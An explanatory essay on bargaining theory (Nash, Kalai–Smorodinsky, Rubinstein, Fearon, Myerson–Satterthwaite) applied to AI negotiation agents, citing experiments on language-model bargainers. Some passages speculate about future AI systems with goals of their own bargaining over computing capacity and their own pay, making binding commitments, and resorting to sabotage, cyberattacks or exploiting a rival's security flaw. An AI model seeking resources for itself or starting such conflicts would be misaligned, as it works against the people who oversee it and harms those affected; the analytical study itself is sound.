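# Bargaining between equally capable AI systems: what game theory predicts, what experiments show, and whether such equals will exist

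## The question and the basic ideas of bargaining

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from cooperating try to agree on terms. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives house sales, wage negotiations, trade treaties and marriages as examples. In each, the parties prefer some agreement to none but disagree about which one. Companies now use AI systems to bargain with suppliers, and some researchers think later systems might negotiate over much larger things, such as how to divide computing power. Two AI systems are *peers* when they are close enough in ability that neither can reliably outwit or overpower the other. Whether peers would split the gains equally depends on much besides their ability.

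### One hundred units of computing capacity

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, must divide 100 units of computing capacity. If they agree on a division, each gets its share. If they don't agree, each gets 20 units and the other 60 are wasted.

*Utility* is a number that ranks outcomes by how strongly a party's choices favour them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists define it by behaviour alone, without reference to feelings, so that the theory covers bees, firms and countries as well as people. By that standard, an AI system that consistently acts to get more computing capacity has a utility function, whatever goes on inside it. For simplicity, this example assumes that each unit of capacity adds 1 to the utility of whichever system gets it, so 50 units have a utility of 50. In real cases, some units may be worth less than others. If B's work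 needed only 40 units, for example, any more would be worthless to B, and an even split would leave 10 of its 50 units idle.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets without an agreement, here 20 units each. The *surplus* is how much more the parties get in total with an agreement than without one, here 60 units. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Divisions of 50 and 50 or 75 and 25 are both Pareto-optimal, but a division of 40 and 40 is not, because it leaves 20 units unused.

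An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose A and B name their demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it demanded; otherwise, each gets 20. If A demands 75, B does best by demanding 25, and if B demands 25, A does best by demanding 75, so these demands form an equilibrium. *Why the need for a Bargaining Solution?* (2010) concludes that when the sum is $100, every division adding up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium. The same holds for A and B as long as each gets at least the 20 it would get without a deal. Both demanding 90 is also an equilibrium, even though each ends up with 20, because either could rescue the deal only by cutting its own demand to 10.

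So the concept of equilibrium rules out very few outcomes here. *Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which equilibrium the parties will play when there are several, and more intelligence may not solve it. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, argues that settling on one of many Pareto-optimal outcomes is largely separate from bargaining skill. On this view, even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of averting the Cuban Missile Crisis.

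*Private information is* something one party knows about its own position and the other does not. If B secretly had 35 units to fall back on instead of 20, A's offer of 30 would look generous to A, but B would reject it. If B had only 20, it would still have a reason to claim 35.

A *credible commitment* is a restriction on one's own future conduct that the other party has good reason to believe. If A can show B that it is unable to accept less than 70, B must choose between 30 units if it agrees and 20 if it refuses, so it does better to agree. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of tactics on this idea. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider, under which any price above $16,000 costs the buyer a further $5,000. Paying more than $16,000 would now leave the buyer with a loss, so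 a seller who has seen the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An AI system might do something similar with software. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* mentions subagents that must follow instructions which outsiders can audit. Such commitments are dangerous because B may also have locked in a demand for 70 before learning of A's, in which case both get 20.

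### Haggling for a principal and bargaining for oneself

Most AI systems that bargain today are language-model agents acting for a *principal*, which is a person or organisation. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's Claude models interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. The models then made 186 deals for them without human intervention, worth just over $4,000 in total. In such cases, the principal's instructions set the agent's aims, and the principal keeps the gains.

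Delegation changes a negotiation even when the agent is a person. Schelling pointed out that an agent with visibly inflexible instructions can hold a position that the principal, who is free to give way, could not. An AI agent could have the same advantage if the other side can see that its mandate is fixed.

The other setting, which may never come about, involves future systems that pursue goals of their own. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published by DiGiovanni in June 2026, describes what bargaining between such systems could involve. It defines bargaining as any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, up to diplomacy between national projects to build artificial general intelligence. Possible subjects include the division of computing capacity, payment for the AIs' own labour, and the written specification of how a jointly trained successor should behave. Before exchanging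 any offers, the agents choose which commitments to make, how much to learn about the other side's commitments, and whether to wait until they can make better ones. If the bargaining fails, one option is to start a conflict. Little of this comes up when two agents negotiate over a broken bicycle, as they did in Project Deal.

Evidence about agents that haggle for a principal therefore need not carry over to systems with goals of their own. Liang and Xu found that the patience levels announced in their prompts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that their design produced. Today a principal can set an agent's patience in the prompt, but the patience of a system with its own goals would depend on those goals. The agents in the same experiments reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, which may be largely due to how companies train their products to behave, and a system trained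 otherwise might agree far less often. The mathematical theory probably applies more widely, since it deals with preferences and options regardless of what produces them, but it still covers only systems that fit its assumptions.

The settings can overlap. An AI system negotiating for a government would have a principal, and it could also face the stakes and commitment powers that DiGiovanni describes.

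### What "comparably intelligent" can mean

People who call two AI systems equally capable may have any of three things in mind.

Equally capable systems may be two copies of one model. Experimenters call a negotiation between copies *self-play*. It guarantees equal ability but not equal results, because the copies can have different roles, instructions or information. Liang and Xu had buyers and sellers negotiate supply contracts with the same model on both sides. The buyer knew the level of demand and the seller did not, so there was no reason to expect an even split. On average the buyer took 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The game was the same for every vendor's models, and its theoretical solution doesn't depend on who built the bargainers, so the differences must come from how the models tend to bargain.

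The equals that a buyer of AI services is most likely to meet are different models with similar test scores. They are equal in a looser sense, and similar scores are rather weak evidence that two models bargain equally well, because general tests of mathematics or programming may miss whatever decides a negotiation. When Liang and Xu paired the top models of different vendors, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Alibaba's top model was highly capable but was still the weakest seller against other vendors' models.

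A third meaning is that the two systems predict each other equally well. This is the closest to what game theorists assume. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which gave bargaining its modern mathematical form, supposes two highly rational individuals who are "equal in bargaining skill" and each have full knowledge of what the other wants. Copies of one model may come near this, at least if each knows that it faces a copy, since each could ask what it would do in the other's place. Two systems from different developers could have identical test scores but little insight into each other. They would then be equal because both predict badly, which is probably more dangerous than both predicting well.

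Good prediction on both sides does not determine the outcome. Schelling described the resulting regress, in which one party concedes because it thinks the other will not, and the other holds firm because it expects the concession. If both know the range of deals they would both accept, then for any deal in that range, at least one of them would have been willing to give up more, and the other knows it.

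### Why equal intelligence does not imply equal shares

The argument for an even split is that if A and B are alike in every respect, nothing favours one over the other. Nash's theory does give equal gains in this perfectly symmetrical case, but only because Nash assumed the bargainers were equal. The encyclopedia entry *John Forbes Nash Jr* treats this assumption more as a decision to consider only symmetrical ways of bargaining than as a demand of rationality. Without it, the theory allows one party to have more bargaining power than the other, and two equally intelligent systems can differ in many things that confer such power.

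Patience is one source of bargaining power. In Muthoo's main example, a seller values a house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000, so they bargain over a surplus of £20,000. If delay is equally bad for both, they will probably agree on £60,000. If the buyer needs a home urgently and the seller is in no hurry, the price may come close to £69,000, even though neither is cleverer than the other. Similarly, if B has a job to finish by Friday and A has no such deadline, A can hold out for more of the 100 units.

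Resources often help a party in bargaining by letting it wait. Muthoo gives the examples of a union with a large strike fund and a firm with a full warehouse, both of which can sit out a long dispute. An AI system with spare hardware can do the same. Resources also affect a party's attitude to risk. Muthoo shows that when talks might collapse for outside reasons, the party that fears collapse more concedes more to avoid it and so gets a smaller share.

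Alternatives matter too, but an outside offer helps a party only if taking it would be better than the deal already on the table. Muthoo calls this the outside option principle. Suppose that the seller of the house can get £60,000 from the buyer and has a fixed offer from someone else. An offer of £59,000 changes nothing, because the buyer knows the seller would not give up £60,000 to take it. An offer of £63,000 forces the buyer to match it. By contrast, a benefit that a party enjoys during the talks, such as living in the unsold house, can raise that party's share even if the benefit is small, because it makes waiting easier.

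Bargaining power also depends on the ability to make commitments, which can be harder for a more intelligent party. Schelling objected to the phrase "bargaining skill" because it suggests that the advantage goes to the clever, the rich or the strong. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to appear as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate. A crude AI agent with a fixed and visible demand might therefore do better against a flexible one than its general ability would suggest.

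Ability also matters. In Project Deal, the stronger of Anthropic's two models sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the weaker one, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Equally capable systems would not have this advantage over each other, but one could still have the other advantages.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory derives outcomes from stated assumptions. Its conclusions are certain if the assumptions hold, but it is hard to know whether they hold for any actual system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists have traditionally regarded an equilibrium as a tool for analysis rather than a prediction of what anyone will observe. DiGiovanni drops the assumption that advanced AI systems would coordinate on an equilibrium.

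In controlled experiments, researchers have real models play a game whose payoffs the researchers have set, so that they can compare the results directly with the theory. Liang and Xu did this with nine models and 9,840 negotiations. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five leading models met in 15,000 negotiations, and every model played both buyer and seller against every other, which helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the role. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where both bargainers were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the party with less information gained from its ignorance, the opposite of what game theory predicts. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results can shift with the choice of model and the configuration of the software, which makes studies hard to compare. Liang and Xu left out the approval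 steps and cost checks that surround commercial systems. That was sensible for studying the models themselves, but the error rates they found are not those of a working procurement department.

Market trials use real people and real goods, so unlike games with invented payoffs, they can show whether an agent understands what its principal wants and whether the principal notices a bad deal. But researchers have less control over them, and the samples are usually smaller and less representative. The participants in Project Deal, for example, were volunteers from a single company, each with $100 to spend, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive.

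Whether equally capable AI systems will exist is a separate question, and the evidence on it consists of measurements and forecasts. Measurements can show how far apart existing systems are on the tested tasks. Forecasts extend those gaps into the future, so they also depend on an assumption about whether the leading developers will pull further ahead or the others will catch up.

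## Theory: how rational equals would divide a surplus

Nash argued that if A and B are fully rational and equally skilled, their preferences and their disagreement point, meaning what each could get without a deal, determine how they divide the surplus. Economists used to think that facts such as the 100 units and the disagreement point left the division open, and that the rest depended on a vague "bargaining ability". Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recall in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, left the outcome to the bargainers' psychology.

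### Nash's solution

Nash did not model offers and counter-offers. He listed conditions, or axioms, that a solution should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states them as follows:

- Pareto optimality: the parties always settle on a Pareto-optimal deal.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
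- Scale invariance: doubling all of one party's utility numbers, or adding a constant to them, does not change the deal, because it does not change what that party prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a certain deal, and some of the other deals then become impossible, they still choose it.

The rule is to pick the deal that maximises the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and without a deal A would have 20 and B would have none. An even split gives a product of 30 × 50 = 1,500, and so does a split of 70 for A and 30 for B. A split of 60 and 40 gives the maximum, 40 × 40 = 1,600. A gets the 20 units it would have had without a deal, and the two share the surplus of 80 equally.

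To prove this, we can choose utility scales on which disagreement is worth 0 to each party and the deal with the highest product of utilities is worth 1 to each. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could hold a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the (1, 1) deal, and the product would exceed 1. We can then add imaginary deals to make the set symmetrical without letting any total exceed 2. In the enlarged set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only the (1, 1) deal. That deal was also in the original set, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it solves the original problem too.

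Equally skilled bargainers do not always make numerically equal gains. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine small objects between them and no money. The trade that maximizes the product of their utility gains gives Jack Bill's book, whip, ball and bat in exchange for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5, but their utilities are measured on separate scales, so this does not mean that Bill gained more. If the numbers were dollars and the two could pay each other, they would give each object to whoever valued it more, for a total gain of $18, and then use a payment to split that gain equally, at $9 each. Two AI agents that settle in money would be in this simpler position if every dollar mattered equally to their principals.

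### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has long had critics. Nakamura (2025) explains that the axiom keeps the choice fixed even when the loss of some options shifts the balance of bargaining power. Suppose A and B each have 20 units to fall back on, so Nash's solution is 50 and 50. B then finds it has room for only 50 units. B can no longer hope for more than 50, while A can still hope for 80. Nash's solution remains 50 and 50 because that split is still possible.

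Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) proposed a rule that does respond. It gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement point. Here A could gain up to 60 units and B up to 30. The rule gives A 60 units in total and B 40, so each gains two-thirds of its maximum.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule satisfies Nash's other three axioms but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity: if new options don't change the most that one party could get, they must not leave the other party worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose that disagreement is worth nothing, that each party could get a utility of at most 100, and that the best compromise is worth 75 to each. Then a new deal appears, worth 100 to A and 70 to B. Nash's rule selects it, because 100 ×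 70 is more than 75 × 75, and B loses 5 even though no option has disappeared. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule selects a lottery with a 77 percent chance of the new deal and a 23 percent chance of B's favourite one, which is worth about 77 to each.

The two rules also differ when the parties have different attitudes to risk. Suppose both disagreement points are zero, A values units linearly, and B's utility is the square root of its share. B's utility is then 10 from 100 units and 5 from 25 units, so B values 25 units for certain as much as an even chance of 100 or nothing. If a is A's share, Nash's rule maximises a × √(100 − a). This product is largest when 100 − a = a/2, which gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each party the same fraction of its best utility, so a/100 = √(100 − a)/10, which gives A 61.8 units and B 38.2.

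Kıbrıs, who works the same case as a tariff negotiation, also describes two rules that do without scale invariance. The egalitarian rule equalises the gains in utility, and the utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the utilities. In this case the four rules give very different results:

| Rule | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| Egalitarian | 9.5 | 90.5 |
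| Utilitarian | 99.75 | 0.25 |

The egalitarian and utilitarian figures depend on how each system's utility is scaled. Multiplying B's utility by 10, which doesn't change B's preferences, would change the egalitarian split to 61.8 and 38.2 and the utilitarian split to 75 and 25. Anyone who uses these rules therefore has to decide how one AI system's utility compares with another's. Two systems that regard different rules as fair might also demand more than 100 units in total.

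Under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, risk aversion reduces a party's share, so a risk-averse party has a reason to lie about its preferences. If A and B reported their utilities to a program that applied Nash's rule, B could get 50 units instead of 33.3 by claiming to value units linearly. According to Kıbrıs, a party's best report under Nash's rule is the least risk-averse version of its preferences, whatever the other party reports. If both parties do this when dividing a single good, each gets half.

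### Rubinstein's alternating offers

An arbitrator could apply any of these rules without considering how the parties would have bargained. But Nash wanted to predict what bargainers would do, and a model of their actual moves is more convincing for that purpose. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a model in which A proposes a division and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, a period passes and B makes a proposal. They continue to alternate, with no limit on the number of rounds.

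In this model, parties value a payoff less the later they receive it. A party's *discount factor*, δ, is the present value to it of one unit received one period later. With a discount factor of 0.9, 10 units in the next period are worth 9 now. A more patient party has a higher discount factor.

*Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) shows that any division can be an equilibrium if both parties always propose it and always refuse less, so ordinary equilibrium does not predict which division they will choose. But some of these refusals are bluffs. Suppose that B insists on 70 percent and has a discount factor of 0.9. If A offers 65 percent, B would do better to accept, because refusing would bring 70 percent one period later, which is worth only 63 percent now. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such bluffs because it requires each party's strategy to be a best reply from every point in the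 game onwards, including points that the parties never reach.

To find it, let x be A's share when A makes the offer and y be B's share when B makes the offer. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the discount factors of A and B.

1. When A makes the offer, B could refuse and get y a period later, which is worth δ₂y now. A offers exactly that much and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y.
2. When B makes the offer, the same reasoning gives y = 1 − δ₁x.
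3. Substituting for y gives x = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁x), and therefore x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, A gets 0.1/0.19, or 52.6 percent of the surplus, and B gets 47.4 percent. If B's discount factor is only 0.8, A gets 0.2/0.28, or 71.4 percent. In each case, A offers this split immediately and B accepts it. Because these predictions are exact, experimenters can compare language models' bargaining against them.

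The steps above assume that a party's share is the same every time it makes an offer. Avner Shaked and John Sutton's proof, reproduced by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, does not need this assumption. Let m be the least that A could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when A offers first, and let M be the most that B could get when B offers first. B would accept anything above δ₂M, so m is at least 1 − δ₂M. A can refuse B's offer and get at least m a period later, so M is at most 1 − δ₁m. Together, these two bounds imply that m is at least (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). By a similar argument, A can never get more than this, so there is only one equilibrium outcome.

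The result is very different if each round costs a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the prize. An AI agent that pays for the computation behind each message has such a cost. If A offers first and its cost per round is even slightly lower than B's, A gets the entire surplus. If A's cost is higher, A gets only as much as one round costs B. If the costs are equal and small, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties waste time rejecting offers before they agree.

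### Offers every millisecond

Going first gives A an advantage because B must wait a period before making its own offer. The advantage shrinks as the period gets shorter. The table starts from discount factors for one day and shows what happens when the parties exchange offers more often.

| Time between offers | First mover's share, both factors 0.9 | A's share if A starts, factors 0.9 and 0.8 | A's share if B starts, factors 0.9 and 0.8 |
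|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 52.6% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| One hour | 50.1% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| One millisecond | 50.0% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

As the time between offers approaches zero, A's share approaches ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the rates at which A and the other party discount the future. A discount factor of 0.9 a day corresponds to a rate of about 0.105, and a factor of 0.8 to about 0.223. For machines that trade offers in milliseconds, making the first offer gives almost no advantage, but patience matters about as much as before. This is because the split depends on how much each side loses per day without a deal, which doesn't change when they send messages faster.

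Speed creates a different problem when the parties can't divide the prize finely enough. In *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, van Damme, Selten and Winter (1990) proved that if money has a smallest unit and offers follow each other quickly enough, any division can be the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For a dollar divided into whole cents, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein put the threshold at a discount factor of 0.99 per round. Above it, waiting one more round costs less than a cent, so it can be rational to refuse an offer that is one cent too low. Parties with a discount factor of 0.9 per day pass this threshold if their offers are less than about two and a quarter hours apart.

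Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein thought that the exception would seldom matter, because bargainers usually distinguish shares more finely than costs of delay. But software that measures time in milliseconds and prices in cents may well distinguish costs of delay more finely than shares. Smaller units of money would help, since van Damme and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed discount rate, the equilibrium payoffs converge to Rubinstein's solution as the smallest unit shrinks to zero.

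### How the two theories meet

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects alternating offers with Nash's solution through two models. In the first, the parties dislike delay, while in the second they don't mind delay but the talks may collapse after any refusal. Each model has a single subgame-perfect outcome, which approaches Nash's solution as the delay or the risk of collapse after each refusal approaches zero.

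Suppose A would have 20 units after a collapse and B would have none. Whoever makes the offer gives the other party just enough that refusing would gain nothing. If each refusal carries a 10 percent risk of collapse, A gets 62.1 of the 100 units when A makes the offer and 57.9 when B does. Both deals have the same Nash product, 42.1 × 37.9, so they lie on opposite sides of the split that maximizes it, which gives A 60. With a 1 percent risk, A gets 60.2 or 59.8, and as the risk shrinks further, both amounts approach 60.

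Nash's formula works only with the right disagreement point. A's 20 units raise its share to 60 if A would have them after the talks collapse, or if A can use them during the talks and both sides are equally patient. If A can get them only by walking out, they are an outside option worth less than the 50 units A could get by staying, and the split is 50 and 50. Before applying the formula to two AI systems, one therefore has to know when their fallback resources become available as well as how large they are.

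If one party is more patient, the division approaches a weighted version of Nash's solution that favours that party as offers become more frequent. A risk that the talks will collapse reduces this advantage, because it makes the two parties' reasons to hurry more similar. For example, if A has a daily discount factor of 0.9 and B has one of 0.8, A gets 67.9 percent when offers are very frequent. If outside events also ended the talks after one day on average, leaving both sides with nothing, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's formula would cut A's share to 52.5 percent.

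### The Nash demand game

Nash (1950) had already proposed in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* to derive the solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. Game theorists call the model he published in 1953 the *Nash demand game*. A and B played this game earlier, when they named their demands simultaneously.

Any two demands that add up to exactly the whole surplus are an equilibrium, as long as neither party gets less than its disagreement point. Some pairs of demands that are too high for any deal are also equilibria. A therefore cannot work out from rationality alone whether to demand 50 or 75.

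Nash addressed this problem by making the parties slightly unsure how much there is to divide, so that a larger demand carries a larger risk of failure. Suppose that each would have 20 units without a deal, that A demands 75 and B demands 25, and that asking for one more unit adds 4 percentage points to the risk. B would gain only 5 units from the deal, so asking for one more raises its expected loss from failure by 0.2 units, and it should ask for more. A would gain 55, so asking for one less lowers its expected loss by 2.2 units, and it should ask for less. Neither has reason to change its demand only when both would gain the same amount from the deal. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches Nash's solution, which here is 50 each.

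The remedy does not always rule out equilibria with no chance of agreement. It also assumes that both parties assign the same probabilities to the size of the prize. Copies of one model might do so, but systems from different developers could easily assign different probabilities.

How much this matters depends on whether the parties can bind themselves. If A could commit to holding out for 75 percent, B could do no better than accept 25, and Rubinstein's single prediction would no longer hold. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share Schelling's doubts about how often people can make such commitments, but they call final demands "overwhelmingly important" where they are realistic. If software makes commitments easier, the demand game may describe AI systems better than alternating offers do.

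### What the exact predictions require

Figures such as 52.6 and 71.4 percent depend on full information, because A cannot work out the right offer without knowing B's discount factor. If A believes this factor is 0.8 when it is 0.9, A will offer B 28.6 percent, and B will refuse if it calculates that it should get at least 47.4 percent.

The parties' rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A's first offer depends on what B would do after refusing it, which depends on what A would do after refusing B's counteroffer. If A suspects that B turns down anything below half, A may do better to offer half. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, the parties also do not learn from past conduct. Even if A has demanded 60 percent in ten rounds in a row, B must still expect A to propose the equilibrium share in the next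 round.

Finally, the order of moves must be fixed, and small changes to it matter. If only one party can make offers, that party has all the bargaining power. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant by Shaked in which a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer. A trader on the telephone, for example, can hang up after a refusal, and so can present each offer as final. The other side believes this threat in some equilibria but not in others, so the theory again gives no single prediction. The same applies to an AI agent that can close the connection after a refusal.

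Rubinstein's model also assumes that the parties do nothing between offers. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let them play a separate game in every period without agreement, as two firms might go on competing during merger talks, and found that this can produce several subgame-perfect equilibria. Adding a third bargainer has a similar effect even if nothing happens between offers. Ray shows that once the discount factor exceeds one half, three parties can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including wasteful ones. If one party makes a greedy proposal, another refuses it because refusing will bring it the whole surplus in the next round. Some responder always gains by refusing, because any proposal leaves at least one of the two with half the surplus or less, and the whole surplus one round later is worth more than that. With only two parties, the proposer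 can offer the sole responder more than the whole surplus would be worth after a delay, so the responder does better to accept.

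## Theory: why equally capable agents can still fail to agree

Some users discussing AI conflict on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, have claimed that sufficiently rational agents never fight, because fighting wastes resources. If two AI systems can predict who would probably win and what the fight would destroy, they can divide the stakes according to that forecast and avoid the losses. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues similarly and adds that different goals alone give no reason to expect war. Economists normally assume that people want different things and still expect them to trade.

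The argument draws on a political science model from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight when both would be better off reaching the same result without a war. The model partly supports the claim, but also shows where it fails.

### Fearon's model

Suppose A and B can fight over the 100 units of computing capacity instead of agreeing. The fight might be sabotage or cyberattacks between two AI systems, or a lawsuit if the agents have clients. Fearon notes that research on out-of-court settlements follows the same logic. The winner takes all 100 units, each side has an even chance of winning, and each loses the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, win or lose. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units to each, so both prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 units to fighting.

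More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of fighting to A and B, as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal to a fight if A's share lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This *bargaining range* is as wide as the two costs combined, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. If A had an 80 percent chance of winning, the range would shift to 70 to 90 units for A but stay the same width.

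Dislike of risk widens the range. With the square-root utility from the earlier example, B would rather have 26 units for certain than an even chance of getting all 100, so there would be room for a deal even if fighting wasted nothing. A party that enjoyed gambling with its survival might prefer to fight. Fearon thinks few national leaders have been like that, but an AI system's attitude to risk might not resemble a national leader's.

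Now suppose that each side believes it would win 65 percent of the time. Each expects 65 − 10 = 55 units from fighting and demands at least that much. Together they demand at least 110 units, more than the 100 available, so no deal can satisfy both. If they were less overconfident and each put its chances at 55 percent, each would need only 45 units, and a deal would still be possible.

The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent, so at least one side must be wrong. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational agents with the same information would give the same probability, so they can disagree only if some of their information is private. Real systems may also disagree because they reason differently from the same evidence, which Fearon classes as bounded rationality.

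Fearon suspected that bounded rationality might explain more of these disagreements than private information. If hidden strength were often the cause, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should have concluded that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

### Why the parties don't just tell each other

A and B can fail to reach a deal even if they agree on their odds of winning a fight. Suppose both know that each is equally likely to win and that A's cost of fighting is 10 units. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 units, but only B knows it. A makes one demand, and B must accept it or fight.

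If A demands 50 units, B accepts, because it could never get more than the remaining 50 by fighting. If A demands 55, B fights only if its cost of fighting is below 5, which happens a quarter of the time. A then gets 55 units three times out of four and the equivalent of 40 when B fights, for an average of 51.25. By Fearon's formula, no other demand gives A a higher average. A rational A therefore accepts a 25 percent risk of a fight that both sides would rather avoid.

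B could try to prevent this by announcing its cost first. But B does best to announce whichever cost brings the smallest demand, regardless of its real cost, so A learns nothing. Fearon proved that in this game, talk that carries no penalty changes neither A's demand nor the risk of a fight, as long as A does not choose its demands at random.

He found the same problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A signal is convincing only if a less determined party would hesitate to send it. Mobilising an army is such a signal because it creates a real risk of war, which both sides wanted to avoid.

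Proving an advantage can also destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew more about their own army, but the Russians had no reason to believe mere boasts, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. An AI system that had found a security flaw in its rival's servers would face a similar problem, because demonstrating the flaw would help the rival fix it.

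### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Private information also destroys deals in ordinary trade, where nobody threatens to fight. A seller usually knows its own cost but not what the goods are worth to the buyer, and the buyer has the opposite problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can make the two trade in every case where the buyer values the goods more, under these conditions:

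- One seller and one buyer negotiate over a single indivisible object, for money.
- Each knows its own valuation but not the other's, and the two valuations are statistically independent.
- The possible valuations fill two ranges that overlap, so it is uncertain in advance whether a trade would benefit both.
- Both parties are risk-neutral.
- Either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

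The theorem covers every possible set of bargaining rules, including any that AI systems might invent, because a mediator could imitate any bargaining game. The mediator would ask both parties for their valuations, work out how they would have played, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, its strategy in the original game would not have been part of an equilibrium. So it is enough to study procedures in which honesty is each party's best policy.

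Getting both sides to report their valuations honestly is expensive. One way is for the mediator to pay the seller the buyer's valuation and charge the buyer the seller's, so that neither can improve its own price by lying. But when a seller with a cost of 20 meets a buyer with a value of 80, the mediator collects 20, pays out 80, and has to cover the difference of 60. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest subsidy that would work. If each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the subsidy averages 16.7 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from trade.

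Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure in which the buyer and seller each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. A buyer who writes down its full value makes a mistake: the last dollar of the bid wins only deals that bring almost no profit, and it adds 50 cents to the price of all the others. With valuations from 0 to 100, the following strategies form an equilibrium:

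- The seller asks for 25 plus two-thirds of its cost.
- The buyer offers 8.3 plus two-thirds of its value.

The seller's asking prices are spread evenly between 25 and 91.7, so the chance that a bid of b succeeds is proportional to b − 25, and the average price when it does is (3b + 25)/4. A buyer with value v therefore maximises (b − 25) × (v − (3b + 25)/4), which gives the buyer's strategy, b = 2v/3 + 8.3. The same reasoning gives the seller's strategy.

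A seller with a cost of 20 writes down 38.3, a buyer with a value of 80 writes down 61.7, and they trade at 50. If the cost is 40 and the value is 60, they write down 51.7 and 48.3, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 20. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, a quarter of the full range. This rules out 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get 84 percent of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure meeting their conditions can do better in this case.

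Greater intelligence on both sides does not remove the loss, because the theorem already assumes that both play perfectly. More intelligent systems might estimate each other's valuations better, but this would only partly help. Suppose A and B each learned that the other's valuation lay between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely. The gap they needed for a trade would fall from 25 to 5, but they would still lose 16 percent of the gains available within the narrower range.

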